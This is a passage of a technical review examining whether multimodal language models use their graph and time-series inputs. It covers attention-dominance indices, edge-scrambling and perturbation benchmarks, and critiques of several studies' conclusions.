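Some of the information that graph tokens should carry does not seem to affect the model's answer. *GraphInfer-Bench* (2026) added the titles of neighbouring nodes next to LLaGA's graph tokens. On a citation network, LLaGA's score on a comparison task rose from 0.10 to 0.14 with the titles of direct neighbours, and to 0.56 with titles from two steps away. The titles restored the missing information but also gave the model more text to answer from.

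### Two measures of attention

Once the series or graph is in the sequence, its tokens share the model's attention with the words. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head compares a query vector for the current position with a key vector for each earlier token. A closer match gives a higher score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors.

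Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, a study first posted in August 2025 and since revised, measured these weights in models for images, video, audio, time series and graphs. Let A be the total attention that the answer's tokens pay to one kind of input, and N the number of tokens of that kind. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) compares the average text token with the average token of the other input:

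MDI = (A_text / N_text) / (A_other / N_other)

The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides the text's share of attention by its share of tokens:

AEI = [A_text / (A_text + A_other)] / [N_text / (N_text + N_other)]

The MDI and AEI both equal 1 when text and image tokens get the same attention on average, and both rise as text tokens get more. Suppose a prompt has 100 text tokens and 900 image tokens, and each group gets half of the attention. The MDI is (0.5/100) / (0.5/900) = 9, and the AEI is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Both indices indicate strong text dominance, even though the text and the image get equal total attention.

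The real figures follow the same pattern. They cover the last two layers of each model, and the final column gives the share of attention.

| Model | Other input | Text tokens | Other tokens | MDI | AEI | Other input's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTS-14B | Series | 67 | 33 | 3.52 | 1.37 | 7.6% |
| GraphGPT-7B | Graph | 597 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 14.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Audio | 71 | 80 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 49.3% |
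| VideoLLaMA3-7B | Video | 15 | 2,339 | 157.53 | 76.26 | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image | 119 | 3,584 | 33.10 | 14.24 | 54.4% |

(The MDI comes from per-token attention averaged question by question, so it can differ from what the average counts and shares in the table would give. For ChatTS they would give 5.9.)

By the MDI, text dominates the video model far more than any other, yet video gets about half of that model's attention. GraphGPT is the only model in which the average graph token gets more attention than the average word, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a case where compact, informative tokens reverse text's dominance. But text still gets 86% of GraphGPT's total attention because there is so much more of it. The series in ChatTS gets the smallest share of all, and most of the loss happens early, with its share falling from 19.8% in the first two layers to 5.5% in the middle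 two.

The AEI is also hard to compare between models because its maximum depends on the text's share of the tokens. Text can receive at most 100% of the attention, so the AEI can't exceed 1 divided by that share. For ChatTS that limit is about 1.5, so a value of 1.37 is close to the maximum, while the limit for the video model is about 155.

### Does a longer input dilute attention?

Wu and colleagues explain text dominance mainly by attention dilution. Images, video and audio take up many tokens with overlapping content, so each token gets little attention. To test this, they repeated the non-text tokens five and ten times without changing the text. In ChatTS, the MDI rose from 3.52 to 9.28 and then 16.25. In GraphGPT, it rose from 0.20 to 0.69 and then 1.35, so by this measure the model went from favouring graph tokens to favouring text.

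But the MDI depends on the number of tokens. If the series had kept the same total attention, spreading it over ten times as many tokens would have raised the MDI tenfold. It rose only 4.6-fold, so the series' total share must have gone up. The AEI of 5.13 after tenfold repetition allows a rough estimate of the increase. Text then makes up about 17% of the tokens and gets 5.13 × 17%, or about 88%, of the attention, which leaves 12% for the series, compared with 7.6% before. The same calculation for GraphGPT gives a rise from 14% to about 19%.

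The MDI can rise even when the model scores the copies as no less relevant. Suppose 10 text tokens and 10 series tokens share attention equally, and the series is then repeated to fill 100 tokens with every matching score unchanged. If a single head divides its attention evenly among all the tokens, the series' share rises from 50% to 91% and the MDI stays at 1. If one head reads only text and another only the series, the second head has to spread its attention over 100 tokens instead of 10, so the MDI rises to 10 while the series' total share stays at 50%. Real models presumably lie between these two cases, as does a 4.6-fold rise in the MDI.

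The experiment supports dilution in the narrow sense that each copy gets less attention, but not in the stronger sense that a longer series loses total attention to the text. The audio model is a partial exception. When the audio was five times as long, the model's MDI rose 5.8-fold, so the audio lost some of its total share of attention. At ten times the original length, the rise was only 7.5-fold, and the audio's share was higher than at the start. Wu and colleagues also caution that repeated tokens may disturb the model's position information, so the copies may change more than the input's length.

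Dilution is an especially poor explanation for ChatTS without any copies, because its series has half as many tokens as the text. Wu and colleagues suggest that the task plays a part, since the prompt holds the scaling factors and other details that the model needs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *MaLoRA*, which shares several authors with the dilution study. They found that image keys and text keys form clearly separate groups, and argue that queries shaped by language training match text keys better. This could apply however few tokens the series has. But separate groups of keys could still match the queries equally well, and Zheng and colleagues tested only images.

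### Removing tokens and removing the image

Wu and colleagues also tried removing image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the reverse of repetition. They either dropped tokens at random or kept only those that an existing method, FasterVLM, ranked as most important.

| Image tokens removed | MDI | Accuracy on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.63 | 33.23% |
| 90%, at random | 3.49 | 30.29% |
| 90%, keeping the most important | 3.46 | 33.70% |

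Most of the image tokens were evidently redundant for these questions. Accuracy depended on which tokens remained, since the two methods lowered the MDI by almost the same amount but only one preserved accuracy. The MDI fell 4.5-fold while the number of image tokens fell tenfold, so the image's total share of attention went down. A lower index is therefore not evidence that the model was using the image more. In a video test, keeping the better half of the tokens raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, while keeping a random half lowered it to 58%. Wu and colleagues did not test compression on series or graphs, which have far fewer tokens to remove.

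They also checked whether the model favours text when the image is unnecessary, which would be sensible. They sorted questions into five equal groups by MDI and compared accuracy with and without the image in each. In the group with the lowest MDI, LLaVA got 15% right with the image and 20% without it. In the group with the highest MDI, it got 30% right with the image and 10% without it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model pays the least attention to images when they matter most. I read the same result as showing that the image made the largest difference to the answers where text tokens dominated most. The 20-point drop in accuracy is much better evidence that the model uses images than the MDI is that it neglects them. The result is tentative because it comes from one model and one benchmark. The reported accuracies are also all multiples of five, which would fit groups of 20 questions.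 If the groups were that small, the 5-point difference in the lowest group would be a single question.

### Attention is not proof of use

A token can receive high attention and still contribute nothing, because an attention head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) notes earlier evidence that a few uninformative image tokens receive much of the attention. A model can also attend to the right input and still answer incorrectly. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The model wrongly answered yes, and its attention to the image was highest at the layer that produced the wrong answer.

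Low attention is just as ambiguous. As with graph tokens, later layers can get information about the series from the words of the question. In a long answer, they can also get it from the model's own earlier description of the series. *Lapras* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that once a model has written such a description, its later reasoning depends mostly on it. In the attention study, ChatTS wrote about 190 tokens per answer. If only a few of them needed the series, we would expect low average attention to the series even from a model that read it carefully.

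Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* that graph tokens kept relevant information and received attention throughout the model, but that models used them unevenly. In the extreme case, if an encoder produced the same tokens for every road map, closing a road would never change the language model's answer, even if the model gave those tokens half of its attention.

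## Answering graph questions from node text instead of connections

Most tests of graph-language models use text-attributed graphs and ask for a node's category, such as the subject of a paper in a citation network. A model could infer the subject from the paper's own abstract, the text of linked papers or the pattern of citations. Researchers have removed or scrambled these sources one at a time.

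### Neighbours as extra text

In an early study, *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts in Text-Attributed Graphs* (2023), Huang, Zhang and colleagues prompted ChatGPT and the small open model LLaMA-2-7B without further training. Each prompt gave a paper's text, followed by its neighbours' titles under headings such as "It has following neighbor papers at hop 1", where a hop is one step along an edge. They then deleted the headings, leaving only the list of titles. This changed ChatGPT's accuracy by at most 1.8 points across five prompt styles, and raised it in four of them.

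They also rewired each paper's neighbourhood at random in three ways. The language models lost 0.25 points on average, while graph neural networks lost 5.55. But LLaMA-2 lost 3.9 points on one dataset and 6.3 on another when the rewiring arranged the direct neighbours in a single path. A path puts most of the former neighbours more than two steps away, so these prompts may have contained fewer titles.

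Huang and colleagues conclude that the models treat such a prompt as a paragraph with some useful phrases in it. Accuracy fell when they removed neighbours in the same category as the paper being classified and rose when they removed neighbours in other categories. Neighbours also helped more when the paper's own text was short. The best neighbour prompt beat the plain prompt by 1.1 to 8.6 points with a title and abstract, and by 1.2 to 12.9 points with only a title, depending on the dataset.

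Most of the best prompts also included the categories of neighbours in the training data, and a model can copy those categories. On a graph of Amazon products where the only text was each product's name, including the neighbours' names added 2.1 points, and including both their names and categories added 6.9.

High text-only scores could mean that the models had memorised the benchmark. To check, Huang and colleagues collected papers from 2023, after the models' training data ended. ChatGPT scored 73.5% on these papers using their titles and abstracts, compared with 74.0% on the older benchmark, so memorisation explains little of its accuracy.

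### Templates with and without structure

Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, asked the same question about models trained on graph data. Their main model, Vicuna-7B, receives each node as a vector computed from its text. They compared three inputs: LLaGA's structural template, with its fixed layout and position vectors; a random sample of direct neighbours without position vectors; and the centre node alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last row is recalculated from their figures.

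| Dataset | Structural template | Unordered neighbours | Centre node only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 88.07 | 88.56 | 85.42 |
| Citeseer (papers) | 80.31 | 80.20 | 77.74 |
| Pubmed (papers) | 92.56 | 94.80 | 94.84 |
| School (web pages) | 66.43 | 82.02 | 91.13 |
| Roman Empire (words) | 48.56 | 59.70 | 62.24 |
| Amazon Ratings (products) | 40.97 | 41.67 | 40.38 |
| Average of all six | 69.48 | 74.49 | 75.29 |
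| Average without School and Roman Empire | 75.48 | 76.31 | 74.60 |

The model's average across the six datasets is highest when it sees only the centre node, but this is due entirely to School and Roman Empire. Without those two datasets, the centre node alone scores lowest, and unordered neighbours score higher than the template, mostly because of Pubmed. With Pubmed also excluded, the averages are 69.8 for the template, 70.1 for unordered neighbours and 67.8 for the centre node alone.

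School is also a weak basis for a general conclusion. It has only 872 web pages, and the result for unordered neighbours had a standard deviation of 12.8 points across runs. Its links mostly join pages of different kinds, so the neighbours' text can easily mislead a model.

The unordered sample also depends on the graph's structure, because the edges determine which nodes are neighbours. Comparing it with the template therefore tests only whether the fixed layout and position vectors add anything. Comparing it with the centre node alone tests whether the edges helped to find useful text. The sample scored higher than the centre node alone by 3.1 points on Cora and 2.5 on Citeseer. On two larger graphs, the gain was 3.8 points for Amazon products and about 1 point for computer science papers.

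The sample also did better than the template at predicting whether two nodes are linked, averaging 83.91% against 81.83%. This is again compatible with the model using structure, because two papers with overlapping neighbour lists are likely to be linked, and the overlap is visible even in unordered lists.

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger language model, with shorter node texts and with a model trained for reasoning. They report the same pattern each time, but they ran these checks only on Cora and School. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the template and the sample scored almost the same on Cora (87.58% and 87.45%) and differed substantially only on School (69.30% and 89.45%).

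### Adapters and molecules

Xu and colleagues also tested the other common design, in which a graph neural network turns the graph into tokens. They replaced the network with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each node's vector separately from its neighbours'. The MLP averaged 76.26% at classifying nodes, compared with 67.07 to 68.24% for three kinds of graph neural network.

School and Roman Empire again account for the difference between the MLP and the networks. On the other four datasets, the MLP averaged 75.5%, two of the networks 75.2% and the third 73.1%. On Roman Empire, the networks' accuracy had standard deviations of 14 to 22 points across runs, which suggests that their training was unstable. In link prediction, the MLP and the best network scored within half a point of each other.

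Bonds partly define a molecule, so one might expect structure to matter more. Xu and colleagues gave the model a vector for each atom and asked three yes-or-no questions.

| Question | MLP | Graph neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Does it inhibit the enzyme BACE-1? | 58.99% | 57.46–58.99% |
| Does it cross the blood-brain barrier? | 54.57% | 51.96–60.29% |
| Does it inhibit HIV? | 96.85% | 96.79–96.82% |

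They take the similar scores as further evidence that structure is unnecessary. But the scores in the first two rows are not far above chance, so none of these models had learned much that structure could have improved. In the HIV data, only about 3.5% of the compounds are active, and a model that always answered "no" would score about as well as any of them. The only sizeable difference, on the blood-brain barrier, favours a graph neural network by 5.7 points.

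In another test, of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, encoders that read molecules and proteins as sequences did about as well as encoders that read their structure. But a molecule's sequence still contains structural information, since the usual text notation specifies its bonds. Replacing the molecular graph with a different one, as in the test of the model Mol-LLM, checks more directly whether a model uses the graph.

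### Ignoring the instruction and ignoring the graph

Zhang and colleagues, who had found that models use their graph tokens unevenly, also tested whether models could use the tokens for anything besides the task they were trained on. Their evaluation, GTEval, runs six published models as released and changes only the instruction, with ten wordings of each change. The new instruction rephrases the task, replaces the categories with broader ones, asks for the least likely category, or is an irrelevant sentence about ducks planning a concert. The table gives each model's average over its datasets, in per cent.

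| Model | Original | Rephrased | New categories | Least likely | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.29 | 81.54 | 13.52 | 2.70 | 3.03 |
| InstructGLM | 82.44 | 56.42 | Invalid output | 14.63 | Invalid output |
| GOFA | 69.98 | 68.74 | 74.56 | 3.00 | 4.13 |
| GraphGPT | 53.96 | 44.14 | 36.49 | 47.61 | 82.37 |
| TEA-GLM | 47.47 | 35.73 | 35.28 | 55.52 | 60.31 |
| GraphTranslator | 26.59 | 16.02 | 20.90 | 70.71 | 91.11 |

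The "least likely" score in the second-to-last column covers only the nodes that the model first classified correctly, and it measures how often the model changes its answer when asked for the least likely category. LLaGA's 2.70% means that it still named the most likely category about 97% of the time. A high score is less informative, because a blank or nonsensical answer also counts as a change. In the last column, a model passes if it names no category at all. GraphTranslator scores highest in both columns but answers only about a quarter of the original questions correctly.

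LLaGA clearly ignores the instruction, but that does not mean it ignores the graph. Graph tokens are its only source of information about the paper, since its prompt contains none of the paper's text in words. To test dependence on the connections, Zhang and colleagues used an attack that searches for damaging edge changes, with as many changes per node as the node has edges. On Pubmed, ignoring the instruction and ignoring the graph do not occur together.

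| Model | Changed its answer when asked for the least likely category | Accuracy with true edges | Accuracy with attacked edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 1.48% | 92.13% | 60.29% |
| GraphGPT | 40.63% | 80.71% | 80.46% |
| TEA-GLM | 60.97% | 79.54% | 79.21% |

LLaGA depends heavily on the edges but hardly at all on the question. GraphGPT and TEA-GLM respond more to the question, but altering the edges barely affects their accuracy. Both also receive the paper's text as words, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they answer mainly from it. This is plausible, but the graph tokens still encode the paper's text after the edges are altered, so the models could also be getting it from there. Removing the written text would have distinguished the two explanations. LLaGA's drop in accuracy is ambiguous too, because a false edge adds an unrelated paper's text to its template.

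LLaGA's graph tokens contain information about citations on Cora, so missing information is not the problem there. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network to predict citations from these tokens, and it did about as well as one trained on the encoder's original output. Both beat a network trained on random vectors. A method that makes a model reconstruct its graph, such as RGLM, therefore has to improve how the language model uses the information, not only whether the tokens contain it.

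LLaGA's attention weights are consistent with its failure to follow instructions. It gave less attention to the words that distinguish the new instruction, such as "least probable", than to the graph tokens or the rest of the instruction. GraphGPT gave those words at least as much attention as the other tokens.

More varied instructions during training helped only partly. Zhang and colleagues retrained LLaGA and GraphGPT with rephrased instructions and new categories, keeping the number of training examples the same. On three datasets, LLaGA's accuracy with new categories rose from 15.7 to 89.9%. Its score on the "least likely" test fell from 2.7 to 1.6%, and when given the irrelevant sentence, it now named a category every time. GraphGPT also got worse on both tests, which the new training examples didn't cover. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the edge attack after retraining, so these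 results don't show whether either model relied more on the graph.

### Citations are often redundant

A model that classifies papers by subject should keep its accuracy under the edge attack, because adding a false citation does not change what a paper is about. An ordinary graph neural network failed to do this, and its accuracy on Pubmed fell from 80.88% to 23.58% in the same attack.

A model may be right to ignore the structure of a citation graph, because that structure can be redundant. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on Cora and Citeseer, adding the neighbours' text to a paper's own text raised scores by only a few points.

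The text in Cora evidently contains most of the answer. Xu and colleagues got 85.4% from the centre node alone, and in Huang and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT got 66.1% from the title and abstract without any training. Petkar and colleagues instead class Cora as a dataset where the connections are enough and the text is not, because their text-only model scored 28.7%. They trained only a few prompt vectors for a single epoch, so the low score probably reflects a baseline that failed to learn.

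The evidence that the connections are enough is that a simple linear classifier on the graph tokens nearly matched the full model. This shows that the language model added little, but the tokens may also carry information from the text. The encoder that produced them took in node features as well as edges, and in Cora those features come from the words in each paper.

### Where scrambling the edges does matter

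The Roman Empire dataset is a better test of whether a model uses connections. Its nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, its edges are grammatical dependencies, and the task is to name each word's role in the sentence. "Emperor" can be the subject of one sentence and the object of another, so the word alone often isn't enough to identify its role.

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, trained a LLaGA-style model on this and three other datasets and scrambled the neighbourhoods to different degrees. The mildest changes only swapped second-step neighbours between direct neighbours, which stayed the same. A stronger change mixed direct and second-step neighbours, and the strongest replaced neighbours with unrelated nodes. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

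| Dataset | Intact | Second-step nodes exchanged | Both steps mixed | Unrelated nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | 78.62 | 79.07 | 76.70 | 70.80 |
| Pubmed | 83.67 | 83.64 | 76.98 | 78.35 |
| Amazon Ratings | 44.86 | 39.77 | 39.75 | 39.13 |
| Roman Empire | 80.89 | 79.10 | 62.90 | 57.84 |

Guan and colleagues emphasise that the mild changes did not affect results on WikiCS and Pubmed, and conclude that language models fail to use connectivity effectively. The fourth column is evidence against the strong version of that claim. Mixing the two steps keeps the same nodes and changes only how close they are to the centre, which would not affect a model that treated the neighbourhood as an unordered set. Yet scores fell by 18 points on Roman Empire and almost 7 on Pubmed.

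Their result also casts doubt on the results for Roman Empire, one of the two datasets behind Xu and colleagues' averages. With the same kind of template, Guan and colleagues reached 80.89% on it, whereas Xu and colleagues reached 48.56%. The two groups used different language models and training settings, including learning rates that differed by a factor of 20. The low score therefore seems to come from how Xu and colleagues trained the model rather than from the template.

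Guan and colleagues also found that attention between node tokens depended largely on their position in the sequence and did not follow the graph. Attention from the words of the prompt matched the graph better, with direct neighbours getting more than the surrounding nodes two steps away. During training, attention from neighbours to the centre node rose on the Roman Empire dataset and fell on the datasets where mild scrambling had no effect. As with the attention indices for other inputs, these weights do not prove that the model uses what it attends to, but here they agree with the scrambling test.

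Limiting each node token's attention to nearby nodes raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 points at the best setting for each dataset. Guan and colleagues also say that a model trained with the limit can run without it and still beat ordinary training. In their figures, this approach gained 0.3 points with a three-step limit but lost 2.5 points with a two-step limit.

### Questions that node text cannot answer

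Some questions, such as whether two stations are connected, can't be answered from the node text alone. Petkar and colleagues built CLEGR, a benchmark of such questions about invented subway maps. One task is to find the shortest path between two stations using only air-conditioned lines. Models with a graph encoder did no better than a baseline that used learned prompt vectors in place of the graph tokens, even on maps about three times as large.

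Petkar and colleagues take this to mean that the models fall back on processing text. However, the prompts also contained the map written out in words, so the baseline had the connections too. The result shows that graph tokens added nothing to a written map, but it does not show how well the models followed the map.

Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how well models handle graphs described in text as the graphs get larger. Their benchmark, GraphGym, has 202 tasks on generated graphs, including classic problems such as finding shortest paths. A model either answers in words or writes a program, in which case the graph can be in the prompt or in a separate file. These are average accuracies in per cent.

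| Nodes | Answer in words | Program, graph in the prompt | Program, graph in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7 | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| 100 | 38.8 | 52.3 | 74.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 23.1 | 71.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 46.3 |

The strongest closed model they name is OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current frontier models. With the graph in a file, the models often chose a correct method even for graphs of 1,000 nodes, so much of the loss in the other columns comes from handling a long list of edges. When the models had to copy the graph from the prompt into a program, they did so correctly only 54.5% of the time. Falling accuracy on large graphs is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a shortcut.

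Wang and colleagues describe a model's use of a ready-made graph library to solve a classic problem as a shortcut. This bypasses the reasoning they want to measure, but the library follows the edges, so the answer is still grounded in the graph.

*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) renumbers a graph's nodes, which leaves the graph unchanged, to test whether models follow written edges or memorise patterns. It tests G1, a pair of small models trained on graph problems with SFT and then GRPO, along with the Qwen models G1 was built from and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss models.

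One task asks for a maximum matching in a bipartite graph, whose nodes form two groups with edges only between the groups. In the benchmark, one group was always numbered 1 to x and the other had the remaining numbers. G1's accuracy fell when the nodes were renumbered to break this pattern. Herbst and colleagues conclude that a model can learn in training to rely on the pattern, a shortcut that comes from the numbers used to write the connections and involves no node text.

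On tasks with numerical answers, G1's answers varied less than Qwen's when nodes were renumbered, mainly because more of them were right. But G1 was the most sensitive to shuffling the list of edges, which separates a node's neighbours in the text, and to changing the list's format, although one unusual format caused most of the variation between formats. The larger gpt-oss model, which had no special training on graphs, scored 88% in three of the four formats.

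In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain when training produces a pattern instead of a method. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict which nodes of a graph are connected. A two-layer model was almost perfect on new random graphs of 20 nodes. But it almost never got the whole graph right when the graph consisted of two separate chains, or of two separate groups, each with all its nodes joined to one another.

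The correct method is to multiply the graph's adjacency matrix A by itself. A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and also along the diagonal, so that a walk can stay where it is. The entry of Aᵏ for two nodes is then positive exactly when they are at most k steps apart. Each attention layer combines three copies of what it receives, so its reach triples:

A → A³ → A⁹

Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers and no negative weights can handle pairs of nodes up to 3ᴸ steps apart, but no farther. In practice, a standard two-layer model had the same limit of nine steps. The chains were ten nodes long, so no pair was more than nine steps apart, and the model could have solved them.

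One shortcut is to count each node's edges and call two nodes connected if both have many. This works well on typical random graphs. It fails on a graph made of two separate groups of ten nodes, each fully joined, because every node has nine edges but no path to the other group.

The training graphs determine which method the model learns. If two connected nodes are 12 steps apart, a two-layer model can't link them by multiplying A, so only edge-counting lowers the loss on that pair. Graphs with unconnected parts favor multiplying A, because edge-counting wrongly joins the parts. When Ye and colleagues kept only training graphs within the nine-step limit, the standard model learned a method that also worked on the chains. But training graphs can also be too easy. A one-layer model with a three-step limit failed on three-step paths after training on graphs with paths of at most two steps.

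Shortcuts can therefore arise from training examples that are too hard for the intended method, as well as from an easy cue. How far this applies to language models is uncertain. Ye and colleagues' networks received the matrix directly and had to answer in a single pass, whereas a language model can write out intermediate steps and so follow a path longer than its layers alone would allow.

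## Answering time-series questions without reading the series

A model given a time series and accompanying text can neglect either one. In question answering, the wording is often the easy cue, much as a paper's abstract is in a citation network. The past values are the easy cue in forecasting, where the model may neglect any accompanying text, so evidence of one kind of neglect is not evidence of the other.

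### Questions that gave away their answers

Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran an early removal test in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*. They used GPT-4 to generate thousands of scenarios, each with a program that produced a matching series, and then to write four-option questions about what would happen if the scenario changed. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 25%.

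| | One series | Two series | Two series, edited options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the series | 92.3 | 52.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 without it | 92.6 | 51.3 | 28.4 |
| LLaMA-13B with the series | 82.5 | 25.8 | 25.6 |
| LLaMA-13B without it | 82.6 | 26.3 | 25.6 |
| Humans with the series | Not tested | 67.0 | 61.7 |

GPT-4 didn't need the series to answer most of the one-series questions. It must have answered at least 85% of them correctly both with and without the series, so the similar scores can't come from gains on some questions cancelling losses on others.

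To fix this, Merrill and colleagues wrote questions that compared two series, and discarded those that GPT-3.5 could answer without seeing either. LLaMA fell to chance, but GPT-4 still got about half right, again with or without the series. They then gave 144 of these questions a new wrong option that looked like the right one but had different numbers, and GPT-4 fell almost to chance. They hypothesise that GPT-4 had been recognising the style of right answers that it had generated itself. The size of the drop fits this, since choosing at random between two lookalikes would halve a score of 52% to 26%. But it fits guessing among all the options equally well.

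The models may ignore the series partly because they cannot read it well. In another test, they saw only the values and had to choose the caption that described them. GPT-4 got 33.5% right and humans got 66.1%, so GPT-4 could read little from a series even when it had no other information to rely on.

### Forecasters that neglect the text

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared three forecasters built around a language model with reduced versions trained on the same data. Each forecaster had three reduced versions, which either removed the language model or replaced it with one small layer. Across 13 datasets and two error measures, a reduced version did best in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. If all four versions were equally good, a reduced one would do best in 19 or 20 of the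 26 comparisons by chance, so the OneFitsAll result suggests that the language model made no difference, not that it did harm.

These forecasters did use the series. On one dataset, shuffling the values raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and that of the reduced versions by 50 to 56%. The language model was the redundant part. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) argues that removing language should leave Time-LLM largely intact because the main computation on the series does not take place through words.

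Text supplied with the series can be equally redundant. Merrill and colleagues gave GPT-4 captions that sometimes described the future of the series it was forecasting, but the captions reduced its error in only 1,040 of 2,000 cases. Sun, Qian and Tsang (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models*, found that Time-LLM often did best without text when it used GPT-2, although text helped when it used Llama 2. The audit *Semantics or Structure?* (2026) tested three newer designs on a standard benchmark and found that replacing the text with an empty string or with text from another subject changed the average error by less than 0.5%. The gains that earlier work credited to text came from a column of numbers supplied with it.

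Other forecasting models do use the text. In *TAC-Time* (2026), assigning the texts to the wrong dates made forecasts worse. In *Pythia* (2026), replacing the text vectors with random ones raised the smallest model's error by 6%, but a larger model's by only 0.3%. Whether a model ignores the text therefore seems to depend on the model, its training, and whether the text adds anything to the past values.

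### Six ways to change the series

Chen and colleagues, whose audit of time-series systems was the earlier example of gains and losses cancelling out, went on to test more widely whether systems ignore the series. They built COMMON-TSQA, a benchmark of 2,600 questions from ten existing sources, and removed questions that overlapped with the systems' available training data. The benchmark covers six tasks: forecasting, detecting anomalies, recognising patterns, comparing series, diagnosing causes and choosing an action.

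The tests covered four specialised systems. ChatTS receives the time series through an encoder, TimeOmni-1 and Time-MQA receive the values as text, and TimeOmni-VL receives them as a picture. ChatTS has 14 billion parameters, and the others are built on 7-billion-parameter models. Judged by benchmark scores, the specialised training had clearly worked. TimeOmni-1 beat its base model by 24 to 49 points on every task scored by accuracy in its own benchmark.

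Each question appears once with the original series and six more times with a changed one, while the wording stays the same:

- Shuffle puts the values in random order.
- Flat replaces every value with the series' mean.
- Noise draws random values with the same mean and spread.
- Swap inserts a series from a similar question.
- Removal leaves the series out.
- Zero replaces every value with 0.

Results of the removal test varied widely by system and task. The figures are percentages, and the last column counts any change of answer, including from one wrong answer to another.

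| Task | System | Right with the series | Right without it | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising patterns | ChatTS | 59.91 | 59.23 | 30.50 |
| Recognising patterns | TimeOmni-VL | 58.35 | 58.91 | 47.95 |
| Comparing series | TimeOmni-VL | 53.00 | 35.59 | 55.85 |
| Choosing an action | TimeOmni-1 | 43.43 | 21.14 | 62.94 |
| Choosing an action | ChatTS | 26.14 | 26.29 | 25.71 |
| Detecting anomalies | ChatTS | 62.46 | 54.39 | 8.77 |

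When the series was removed, 14.1% of ChatTS's pattern-recognition answers changed from right to wrong and 12.8% from wrong to right, so its accuracy barely moved. TimeOmni-1's accuracy in choosing an action halved, so that score did depend on having a series. ChatTS scored about the same on that task with and without the series, but its score was already too low to fall much.

The other changes help explain these results. The first three rows show accuracy in per cent. The last row shows forecast error, where lower is better, scaled so that series of different sizes are comparable.

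| | Original | Shuffle | Flat | Noise | Swap | Removal | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTS, patterns | 59.91 | 48.15 | 23.76 | 45.75 | 59.07 | 59.23 | 23.76 |
| TimeOmni-1, actions | 43.43 | 23.43 | 26.29 | 21.14 | 34.29 | 21.14 | 29.16 |
| TimeOmni-VL, actions | 49.71 | 23.43 | 30.29 | 30.86 | 42.86 | 27.43 | 26.29 |
| TimeOmni-1, forecast error | 1.739 | 1.929 | 1.321 | 2.060 | 26.848 | 17.418 | 7.235 |

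On pattern questions, ChatTS does as well with another question's series, or with no series, as with the correct one. It does respond to the series, since replacing it with a flat one cuts the score to 23.76%. Many of the answers probably fit any ordinary series of that kind or can be inferred from the options.

On the action task, TimeOmni-VL lost 22 points when the series was removed but only 7 when it was swapped for the wrong one. TimeOmni-1 lost 22 and 9 points, respectively. So even a wrong series was enough to avoid most of the drop. Either the similar questions often called for the same action, or the systems partly failed because an expected input was missing.

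### Fallback answers

Without the series, each of the four systems gave the same answer to every anomaly question. Three always answered "normal", which was right for 45.61% of the questions, and ChatTS always answered "anomalous", which was right for the other 54.39%. These scores only reflect how common each answer is in the data.

Without the series, ChatTS answered "anomalous" to every question. Removing the series changed only 8.77% of its answers, so it must have answered "anomalous" to about 91% of the questions when it had the series. It answered "normal" to the other 25 or so of the 285 questions, and all but one of those answers were right. ChatTS could therefore recognise some normal series very reliably, but for the rest it gave the same answer as it did without the series.

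In forecasting, the systems fell back on the historical mean. Flattening the series lowered the error of all three systems that produced usable forecasts, and TimeOmni-1's fell the most, from 1.739 to 1.321. The flat series still gave TimeOmni-1 the right level, and removing the series altogether raised the error tenfold.

Suppose the flow at a junction alternates between 200 and 600 vehicles an hour, and the next two values are 600 and 200. A model that reverses the alternation forecasts 200 and 600, and is off by 400 both times. Given a flat series of 400s instead, it forecasts 400 and is off by only 200 each time. The model reads the original series but extends the pattern so badly that a constant forecast is more accurate.

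Chen and colleagues checked this by measuring how far each forecast was from the mean of the original history. Flattening moved nearly all forecasts closer to that mean. This more often reduced the error for TimeOmni-1 and Time-MQA, but more often increased it for TimeOmni-VL, even though that model's average error fell slightly. A lower error after flattening is therefore evidence that a model extrapolates poorly, not that it ignores its input.

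### When the right answer changes

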